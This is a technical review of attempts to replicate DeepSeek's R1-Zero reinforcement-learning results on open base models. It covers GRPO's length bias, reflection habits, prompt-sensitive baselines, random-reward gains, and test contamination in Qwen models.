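The weakest base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, improved mainly on one benchmark. Their RL training used mostly GSM8K's training problems, and the GSM8K test accounts for 58% of Llama's gain and 67% of Mistral's. Neither model solved any AIME 2024 problems before or after RL, with one attempt per problem.

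The recipe could also fail outright. When Mistral-7B was trained on the hard problems, almost none of its answers earned a reward, and they grew longer without becoming more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in a similar way when the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any answer outside the required format. DeepSeek's format reward was less severe because it was added to the accuracy reward, so this collapse doesn't show that formatting rules held R1-Zero back.

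SFT before RL lowered Mistral-Small-24B's final score. The model averaged 49.6% with RL alone, 44.6% with 20 steps of SFT on general instruction data before RL, and 34.0% with 4,000 steps. SFT before RL had raised MiMo's score. The most likely reason for the difference is the SFT data. Xiaomi's data included distilled answers, while Zeng and colleagues used conventional examples and suspect that imitating them restricted what the model would try during RL.

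### Matching DeepSeek's score at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek's zero-RL version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on AIME 2024. The first attempt in *DAPO* used ordinary GRPO on the same base model and scored 30%. The researchers then made five cumulative changes.

| Change added to GRPO | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
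| Penalize answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token in a group of answers equal weight | 42 |
| Replace questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

GRPO can't learn from a question when all its sampled answers earn the same reward, so the last change was to keep sampling until each batch contained only questions with mixed results. This change seems to have helped most, but the table doesn't show what any change would do alone.

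They suspect that DeepSeek left important details out of its paper. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* casts some doubt on this, because it reached 48.1% with plain PPO and none of these techniques. Outsiders did match DeepSeek's score, but they disagree about what it takes. The scores of 47%, 48.1% and 50% are too close to rank the recipes, since they all lie within one AIME problem of each other.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also reports needing only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. Each of its steps used 8,192 answers (64 for each of 128 questions), while each step of R1-Zero's run used 512. If DeepSeek also used 512 answers per step to train its Qwen model, Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled more answers in total.

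### Longer answers and GRPO's division by length

Answers can grow longer during training for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. DeepSeek presented the steady growth of R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Answers also grew in nine of the ten base models that Zeng and colleagues trained, but Mistral-7B's longer answers were gibberish in several languages.

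Liu and colleagues found another reason in GRPO. The original algorithm multiplies each token's update by the answer's advantage, then divides by the number of tokens in the answer. If a model writes four answers to one question, two right and two wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

| Answer (invented) | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in the corrected version |
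|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.010 | +0.0005 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the short one. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more strongly than long ones, and the model's wrong answers can gradually get longer. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

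Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant (1,000 in the table) regardless of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages here become +0.5 and −0.5. The second change removes the extra weight GRPO gives to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division of the loss by answer length. Answers lengthened under both while rewards were rising, but kept lengthening only under GRPO after rewards levelled off. Wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. Five public implementations of PPO also divide by length, including *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s, so some of the growth in answer length that project reports may be an artefact.

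The division can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zeng and colleagues had removed it from their version of GRPO and their models' answers still got longer. Endless repetition doesn't explain the growth either, since fewer than 5% of answers hit the length limit for most of their base models.

It is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. DeepSeek wrote its objective in terms of whole answers, which doesn't show how its software weighted individual tokens. Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and measured the length of the answers, apparently in characters. Correct answers averaged 621 for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206, so both grew about eightfold. If the bias had been the main cause, one would expect incorrect answers to have grown much more than correct ones. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero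 correctly answers harder questions than its base does, and harder questions need longer answers.

### Reflection before any RL

DeepSeek also described an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. Marjanović and colleagues observe that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this behaviour. Many readers thought RL had created this skill.

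Liu and colleagues tested that by running V3-Base, which had had no RL, with R1-Zero's prompt template. Its answers already included "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and proposals to recheck the problem's conditions. The researchers counted such cases only when the text matched a list of phrases and a second language model agreed, since either method alone made mistakes. For instance, an answer may say to increase a number and "check again" as part of an ordinary search, without reconsidering anything.

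R1-Zero reflects more often than V3-Base, so RL strengthened the habit. It is less clear whether the habit helps. For questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, the researchers sampled 100 answers and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, because a model may reconsider mostly when an attempt is going badly, and such attempts would fail more often anyway.

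RL changes these habits more in some base models than in others. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the reasoning in answers to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already checked their work often before RL, which raised their scores but hardly changed how often they checked. Checking and backtracking appeared in almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's answers before RL and in about half afterward. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B verified results and worked through cases three to four times as often after RL as before.

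These counts conflict with *DAPO*, which reports virtually no reflection early in its training of Qwen2.5-32B. *DAPO* supports this with a few sample answers, so the systematic count on the same base model deserves more weight, although the two projects used different prompts.

Keyword counts are a poor substitute for such labelling. While DeepSeek-Math-7B was training, the share of answers with words like "recheck" hardly changed, but the labelled behaviours clearly increased. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* found that correct answers containing "wait", "however" or one of three similar words were longer than average, and took this as a sign that reflective answers used extra thinking time. But longer answers are more likely to contain any given word, so the same pattern would appear even if reflection had no effect.

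### Why the same RL helped Qwen more than Llama

If base models have different habits before RL, those habits might explain why some gain more from it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search more than mathematical knowledge, which helps keep differences in knowledge out of the comparison.

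Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical PPO training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%, so RL raised Qwen's score by roughly 30 percentage points more than Llama's.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
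- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working from the target towards the given numbers

Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. It even showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size.

So far this is only a correlation, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. Testing more base models wouldn't solve the problem, because those with more reasoning in their training data would tend to have both better habits and better mathematical ability.

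Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's habits and repeated the RL. They first gave it a short round of SFT on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display chosen habits, a step they call priming. The primed Llama improved about as much as Qwen during RL. They also primed Llama with other data to rule out simpler explanations.

| What Llama saw before RL | Result after RL on Countdown |
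|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions with all four habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | The same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as the real solutions | About 30–35% |

Neither extra SFT alone nor longer answers can explain the improvement, because the placeholder runs also used SFT, on text as long as the real solutions. Llama can't simply have copied correct answers either, because wrong solutions worked just as well. In a partial test of the reverse, Qwen primed with empty reasoning stopped using the habits during RL and did worse.

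A further experiment introduced the habits at a stage closer to pretraining. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with written-out reasoning, and trained separate copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After RL, the copy trained on text that showed the habits again performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

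This is good evidence that such habits can cause a base to gain more from RL, but weaker evidence that a base must have them beforehand. Mistral-Small-24B almost never checked its work before RL, yet its gain was among the largest in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. A habit that appears in one answer in a thousand may be enough if RL samples enough answers. The priming examples may also have taught Llama more than the four habits, such as a tidy way to lay out a search. The experiments also cover only one game and two small models.

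The base model's mathematical knowledge also affects how much RL improves it. Liu and colleagues found that RL raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on five mathematics tests from 3.3% to 6.8%. When the model first had extra pretraining on mathematical text, RL raised its average from 6.0% to 14.8%.

### Base scores that depend on the prompt

A replication can also exaggerate its gain by underestimating the base model's score. Liu and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B three times, each with a different prompt. Given suitable training problems, all three runs finished with an average of about 40% across five tests, but their starting scores were very different.

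| Prompt | Base score (%) | Approximate gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 32 |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 24.2 | 16 |
| The question with nothing added | 33.1 | 7 |

All three runs started from the same weights. Someone using R1-Zero's template would report more than four times the gain of someone using the bare question, and most of the difference would come from RL recovering performance lost to the template. The 7B version of the base averages 0.0% with R1-Zero's template and 38.2%, its best score, with the bare question. Oat-Zero-7B, trained from that base, scores 51.4%, which is 24.9 points above the base's score with Qwen's template but only 13.2 above its best score.

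The same problem affects tests outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues report that RL on their 8,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-32B from 62.7% to 82.5% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and they present this as generalization. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports 83.3% for the same base model and 84.9% for its own RL-trained version. The base model evidently already had the knowledge, and the 20-point gain probably reflects a prompt or scoring method that suited it badly. Mistral-Small-24B's jump from 31.7% to 78.8% looks even more suspicious, because its starting score is close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

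This also weakens a result relevant to the pass@k dispute. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the RL-trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base at every number of attempts up to 128. Zeng and colleagues conclude that RL did more than rerank answers the base could already give. But they appear to have prompted this base with Qwen's chat format, whose special markers it had probably seldom seen. If the format disrupted most of its attempts, the base would look less capable at every k. Rerunning the base with a plain prompt would be an easy way to check.

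Small tests and single runs make scores noisy. When Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 with one run per problem, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 40.0% after RL training. Averaged over 32 runs, it rose from 8.6% to 24.0%, so the single run overstated the gain by 11 points. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* averages over 16 answers per problem and *DAPO* over 32, which removes most of the noise from single runs.

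However, averaging over answers doesn't remove the variation between training runs. These projects don't report how much their main results vary across repeated runs, although *DAPO* warns that small changes in starting conditions can grow into large differences. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) covers pitfalls of this sort and how to make such results reproducible.

### How far the replications fall short of R1-Zero

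| Run | Parameters | Answers sampled during RL | Longest answer allowed (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 671B, 37B active per token | 5.3 million | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 32B | About 9.8 million | Not stated |
| DAPO | 32B | 8,192 per round, total not stated | 20,480 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.5B to 32B | About 0.8 million in 100 steps | 8,192 |
| Countdown experiments | 3B | About 0.26 million | 1,024 |

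The largest of these base models has about a twentieth of V3-Base's parameters, but the difference in RL compute is harder to determine. The compute needed to generate a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, which is similar for a 32B model and V3-Base. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also sampled nearly twice as many answers as DeepSeek did. Its run may still have used much less compute, because R1-Zero's answers could be very long, but neither *Open-Reasoner-Zero* nor *DAPO* appears to report GPU hours.

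In one of the low-compute replications, Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero-7B in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 216 GPU hours. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours on faster H800s, more than 450 times as many.

No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the run on V3-Base. Liu and colleagues hosted both V3-Base and R1-Zero, but only to sample answers from them. Tang and colleagues ran zero RL on a larger model, but with a different base and recipe. Even a group with the money could only approximate DeepSeek's run, because DeepSeek hasn't published the questions it used. Two approximate runs from V3-Base, one with GRPO's division by length and one without, would still show how much of the growth in answer length the division can produce at that scale.

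## Hidden pretraining data as a rival explanation

Most replications of R1-Zero started from Qwen bases, and Qwen has not published their pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., June 2025) showed how much that can matter. It ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin toss, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it rewarded correct answers. A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points must reflect something the base could already do, or a fault in the measurement. Several groups have since offered explanations, but they still disagree.

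### Five rewards on the same base

Each run used GRPO for 300 steps with the same questions and settings, and only the reward differed. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL.

| Reward | An answer earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matched the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the base's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matched a wrong answer that the base often gave | 24.1 |
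| Random | a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contained a boxed result, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to understand than the gain from rewarding answers at random. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured largely sound work. To match even a wrong label, the model also has to finish with a readable answer.

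GRPO scores each answer against its group, so a majority of correct answers doesn't explain why random rewards help. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, rewarding answers by coin toss reinforces about six of the correct ones and penalizes the other six, so the average advantage of a correct answer is zero.

Random rewards helped Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models little or made them worse, although correct rewards did improve the OLMo 2 models. The effect of the rewards also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, held after every model's knowledge cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

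### A starting score that was probably too low

Some of the gain may come from the way researchers measured the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their base model scores with those in Qwen's releases and in standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported base model scores that were much too low. In several cases, the RL-trained model scored lower than a properly evaluated base model.

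Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. Adding meaningless placeholder text substantially raised its starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only made up for that loss. Liu and colleagues had found that R1-Zero's template also lowered accuracy.

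This makes the effect smaller, but it doesn't explain how random rewards could train a model to handle a template, or why the same training didn't help Llama.

### Mathematics in Python

Shao and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then wrote the program's output itself, 10.816653826391969, and correctly gave the answer as 3√13. After RL with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code.

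The base model got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) If the share of answers with code had risen from 65% to 95.6% and both accuracies had stayed the same, the overall score would have reached about 59.5%. Using code more often would then account for about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain. This is a rough estimate, because the problems that the base model originally answered without code may not suit code equally well.

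The researchers also changed the habit directly. They made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the base model's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward only for the word "python". After 20 steps, it used code in over 99% of its answers, and its accuracy rose by at least as much as with the prompt.

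Next, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing code. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if code were responsible. But the reward for incorrect answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less than before on harder tests. So code can't be the only useful habit that RL without correct rewards can strengthen. They mention less repetition as another.

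Code doesn't help every Qwen model. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose base model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers and was right less often when it did (39.9%) than when it didn't (61.5%). Nearly all of its improvement during successful RL came from problems where it stopped using code.

### The dispute over clipping

Something must still make training with a random reward favour one habit over another. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues hypothesised that GRPO's clipping was responsible, but left the exact mechanism to future work. By their February 2026 revision, they were presenting clipping as the explanation.

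The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction, here 20%, from its value when the model wrote the answer. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never blocks an increase. It does block decreases below 0.72. Coin-toss rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the clip removes some of the downward pushes, so the token's probability drifts up. A token with a probability of 0.01 has limits of 0.012 and 0.008, both of which it can reach, so it gets no such advantage. If the model already tends to write code, the drift would make it do so more often.

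To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. None of the main runs without clipping reproduced the rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. But when they repeated such runs with other random seeds, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Training often improved accuracy without clipping and could reduce it with clipping. The clip affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point. The paper also derived a bound under which the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction was too small to matter.

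The size comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs. Under random rewards, the ordinary updates point in random directions and mostly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. The total from a small push that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of steps. If each push were 17 times smaller than an ordinary update, the two totals would be equal after 17², or 289, steps, which is about the length of these runs. The actual push may be much smaller than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't rule out clipping. Both groups also saw some unclipped runs improve, so their training results conflict less than their conclusions do.

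Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined push, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, of

n(G − n)/G

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the push towards correct answers is the sum, over the correct answers, of each one's reward minus the group average. With 16 answers, this sum is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so bad rewards can remove less from a strong model. The expected loss under random rewards follows the same formula, which means that random rewards remove the whole push on average. This explains why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why its accuracy rises.

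Chen and colleagues found a gain outside the Qwen family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't achieve similar gains. The Llama result shows that Qwen models aren't the only ones that respond to random rewards, but a distilled model writes long answers, and some of the gain may come from finishing more of them within the 8,192-token limit. Chen and colleagues also note that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out contamination.

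### Test problems in the pretraining data

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains mainly to contamination. Outsiders can't search Qwen's pretraining data, so the researchers gave each model the first 60% of a problem, always chose its most likely next token, and checked whether it wrote the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
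| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and solved it. When shown only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

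A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it has never seen. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems and Llama completed 10.0%, although the exam took place after Qwen had released the model. Giving only the first 60% is a more convincing test because the missing part is longer and the completion rates on new problems fall to zero. The gap between old and new tests is very hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data contained many MATH-500 problems. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a test is uncontaminated, because a model may have seen paraphrases or translations of the problems.

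Finding the problems in a model's memory doesn't prove that random rewards work by retrieving them. To test that, the researchers built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that can't have been in the pretraining data. A typical five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

with the answer 8586.00036544592. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such problems. Correct rewards steadily raised accuracy, eventually beyond what the base achieved with repeated attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

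The researchers conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. But RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in the skills it tests. It requires long, exact decimal arithmetic, while MATH-500 mostly requires choosing a method. A model could be good at choosing methods and poor at exact arithmetic, and random rewards might help only where it is already good. A fairer test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500.

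### Skill without contamination

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. The researchers call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k before RL. Their main evidence comes from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test meant to depend little on stored knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any partial problem from its Operation tasks, and the researchers found no contamination in its Counterfactual tasks either. Both models had high pass@k on these two sets but low pass@k on the Logic tasks.

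| Model and task (accuracy, %) | Before RL | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Counterfactual | 86.4 | 87.2 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
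| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Logic | 28.8 | 23.6 | 19.2 | 34.4 |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on the Operation tasks, so contamination isn't necessary for a large gain. Llama's gain on these tasks was smaller, at 8.8 points. A format reward raised Llama's score by almost as much, 8.4 points, which suggests that much of the improvement was in how the model laid out its answers.

Alignment also predicts the results less well than *Mirage or Method?* claims. On SynLogic, a puzzle set the researchers count as poorly aligned, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2%. Nor does a high pass@k identify a cause, since a model could have one because it is skilled, because it remembers the test, or because it knows the answer but often presents it badly. All three may be true of Qwen on MATH-500.

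### Memorized answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (January 2026) looked inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with spurious rewards for signs that it was answering from memory. They first tracked perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. The correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more likely under the model, while the full text became less likely. In Llama and OLMo 2, both became less likely. They interpret Qwen's diverging results to mean that training had opened a shortcut from a problem to its stored answer.

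They then copied activations from the RL-trained model into the base, one layer at a time, and checked whether the base now gave the right answer. Copying the output of the MLP blocks restored more correct answers than copying the output of attention. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers.

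Yan and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because they treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. That group would also include questions the model now solves because it writes code or formats its answers properly. The neurons they found may control one of those habits instead of memory. The Llama and OLMo 2 controls don't rule this out, because those models didn't gain from spurious rewards. A better control would be a model that gains on an uncontaminated task, such as Qwen2.5-7B on the Operation problems.

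Results on the Minerva benchmark are also hard to explain by memorization. Yan and colleagues chose Minerva and MATH-500 because scores on them changed most under spurious rewards. Yet in the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of Minerva's 272 problems. Either the test missed the contamination, or spurious rewards can produce large gains without it.

Newer Qwen models may have the same problem. Yan and colleagues repeated the partial-prompt test on Qwen3-8B and found the same pattern of contamination as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found no sign of it in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo 2.

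### Identical training on two OLMo 2 checkpoints

All of these studies compare models with different and mostly undisclosed pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. It tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which they couldn't have memorized.

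In an RL experiment, each model normally generates its own answers, so a better model also trains on better text. Mao and colleagues removed this difference. They collected answers from both checkpoints, assigned random rewards once, and trained each checkpoint on both collections, keeping the answers and rewards fixed. They did this 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
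|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both collections, including the one the other model wrote. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because it depends on how many wrong answers the coin toss rewards. That number was the same for both learners, so something about the starting weights must have mattered.

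The effect varies widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, one run rose by 66.5 points while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average, so most of the difference between the first two rows comes from that one run. The last row is better evidence, since its average would still be about 11.7 points without its best run.

Mao and colleagues also ran ordinary RL from many checkpoints in OLMo 2's training. When RL started from the checkpoint at 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. From the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, from 2.5%, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. From early in mid-training, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs reached at least 59%. They describe this as a progression through three stages, but the last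 stage is unstable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens and random rewards, so RL must have made existing skills easier to use. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned a more reliable way to produce its answers, which the instruction about the final line makes plausible.

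This design needs intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute published weights from throughout OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training, so the researchers could choose two models with the same architecture, size and first 3.9 trillion training tokens, the second trained on only about 0.13% more text. With only the finished base model, they could have measured its response to random rewards but not determined when in training that response appeared. Nobody outside Qwen can run the same experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

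Even so, the comparison doesn't show which part of mid-training is responsible. OLMo 2's mid-training mixes several kinds of selected data, and developers usually lower the learning rate at this stage. Because the data is public, a researcher could repeat the training on 5 billion tokens with one kind of data removed.

### Why adding model families doesn't isolate the cause

Shao and colleagues concluded that researchers should test RL methods on several model families. This is sensible, because a method that helps Qwen may do nothing for Llama. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in RL rewards and found that 44 of the 46 that trained a model had used a Qwen model. The version of Shao and colleagues' paper published at ICML in 2026, *Spurious Rewards*, also recommends random rewards as a control. This is sensible too, because a random-reward run gives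 a rough idea of how much of a gain depends on knowing the right answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference between correct and random rewards was only 7.7 points.

Testing more model families shows how widely a result holds, but not why the families differ. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorized far more of MATH-500, writes code when solving math problems, and had more specialized math pretraining. An explanation based on any of these differences predicts that Qwen will gain from RL and Llama won't. Adding OLMo 2 doesn't help much in telling these explanations apart because, like Llama, it doesn't write code and hasn't memorized the test.

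Comparing many more model families might still not separate the explanations, because skill and contamination tend to rise together. A developer who collects more mathematical web pages gets more worked solutions, but also more copies of well-known test problems.

A model's family also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. Code helps one Qwen2.5 model and hurts another. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards barely improved OLMo 2 on competition mathematics, while Mao and colleagues found large gains at some OLMo 2 checkpoints on simpler arithmetic.

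To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one thing within a model family, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they taught Llama new habits before RL. To test for the effect of contamination, researchers would have to pretrain the same model with and without the test problems. The Allen Institute's decontaminated RL data for Olmo 3 helps with its own models, but it can't show what was in the pretraining data for Qwen's models.

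There is good evidence that Qwen2.5 was contaminated on the older tests, and that random rewards can help even without contamination. It is still unclear how much of the original 21.4-point gain came from memorized problems, how much came from code and formatting, and whether clipping contributed. Gupta and Joshi also consider the mechanism unresolved. The Qwen team could answer part of the question by searching its pretraining data for the MATH-500 problems and publishing any matches.

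Hidden pretraining data could also affect the results of studies that never used a random reward. In Yue and colleagues' test on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved four problems that its RL-trained version didn't. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the same base model can complete the rest for four of the exam's 30 problems. If RL made the model less likely to produce a few memorized answers, that could account for much of the loss, although nobody has checked whether these are the same four problems. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown results are less open to this explanation, because a program can generate new puzzles for every experiment.

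## RL experiments where pretraining was known or controlled

Hidden pretraining data limits what studies of Qwen's base models can establish. Other researchers have used models whose earlier training they could inspect or change. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues published both the base model's training text and the RL data. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) added their own mid-training to existing base models before running RL.

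Three more groups controlled pretraining itself. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) saved checkpoints from its own pretraining run and started RL from each. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) pretrained small models on generated arithmetic problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models on chess games.

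| Study | Models given RL | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7B | RL domain; correct or random rewards | Base model and its published data |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B | Mid-training data and amount | Llama's original pretraining; RL questions and algorithm |
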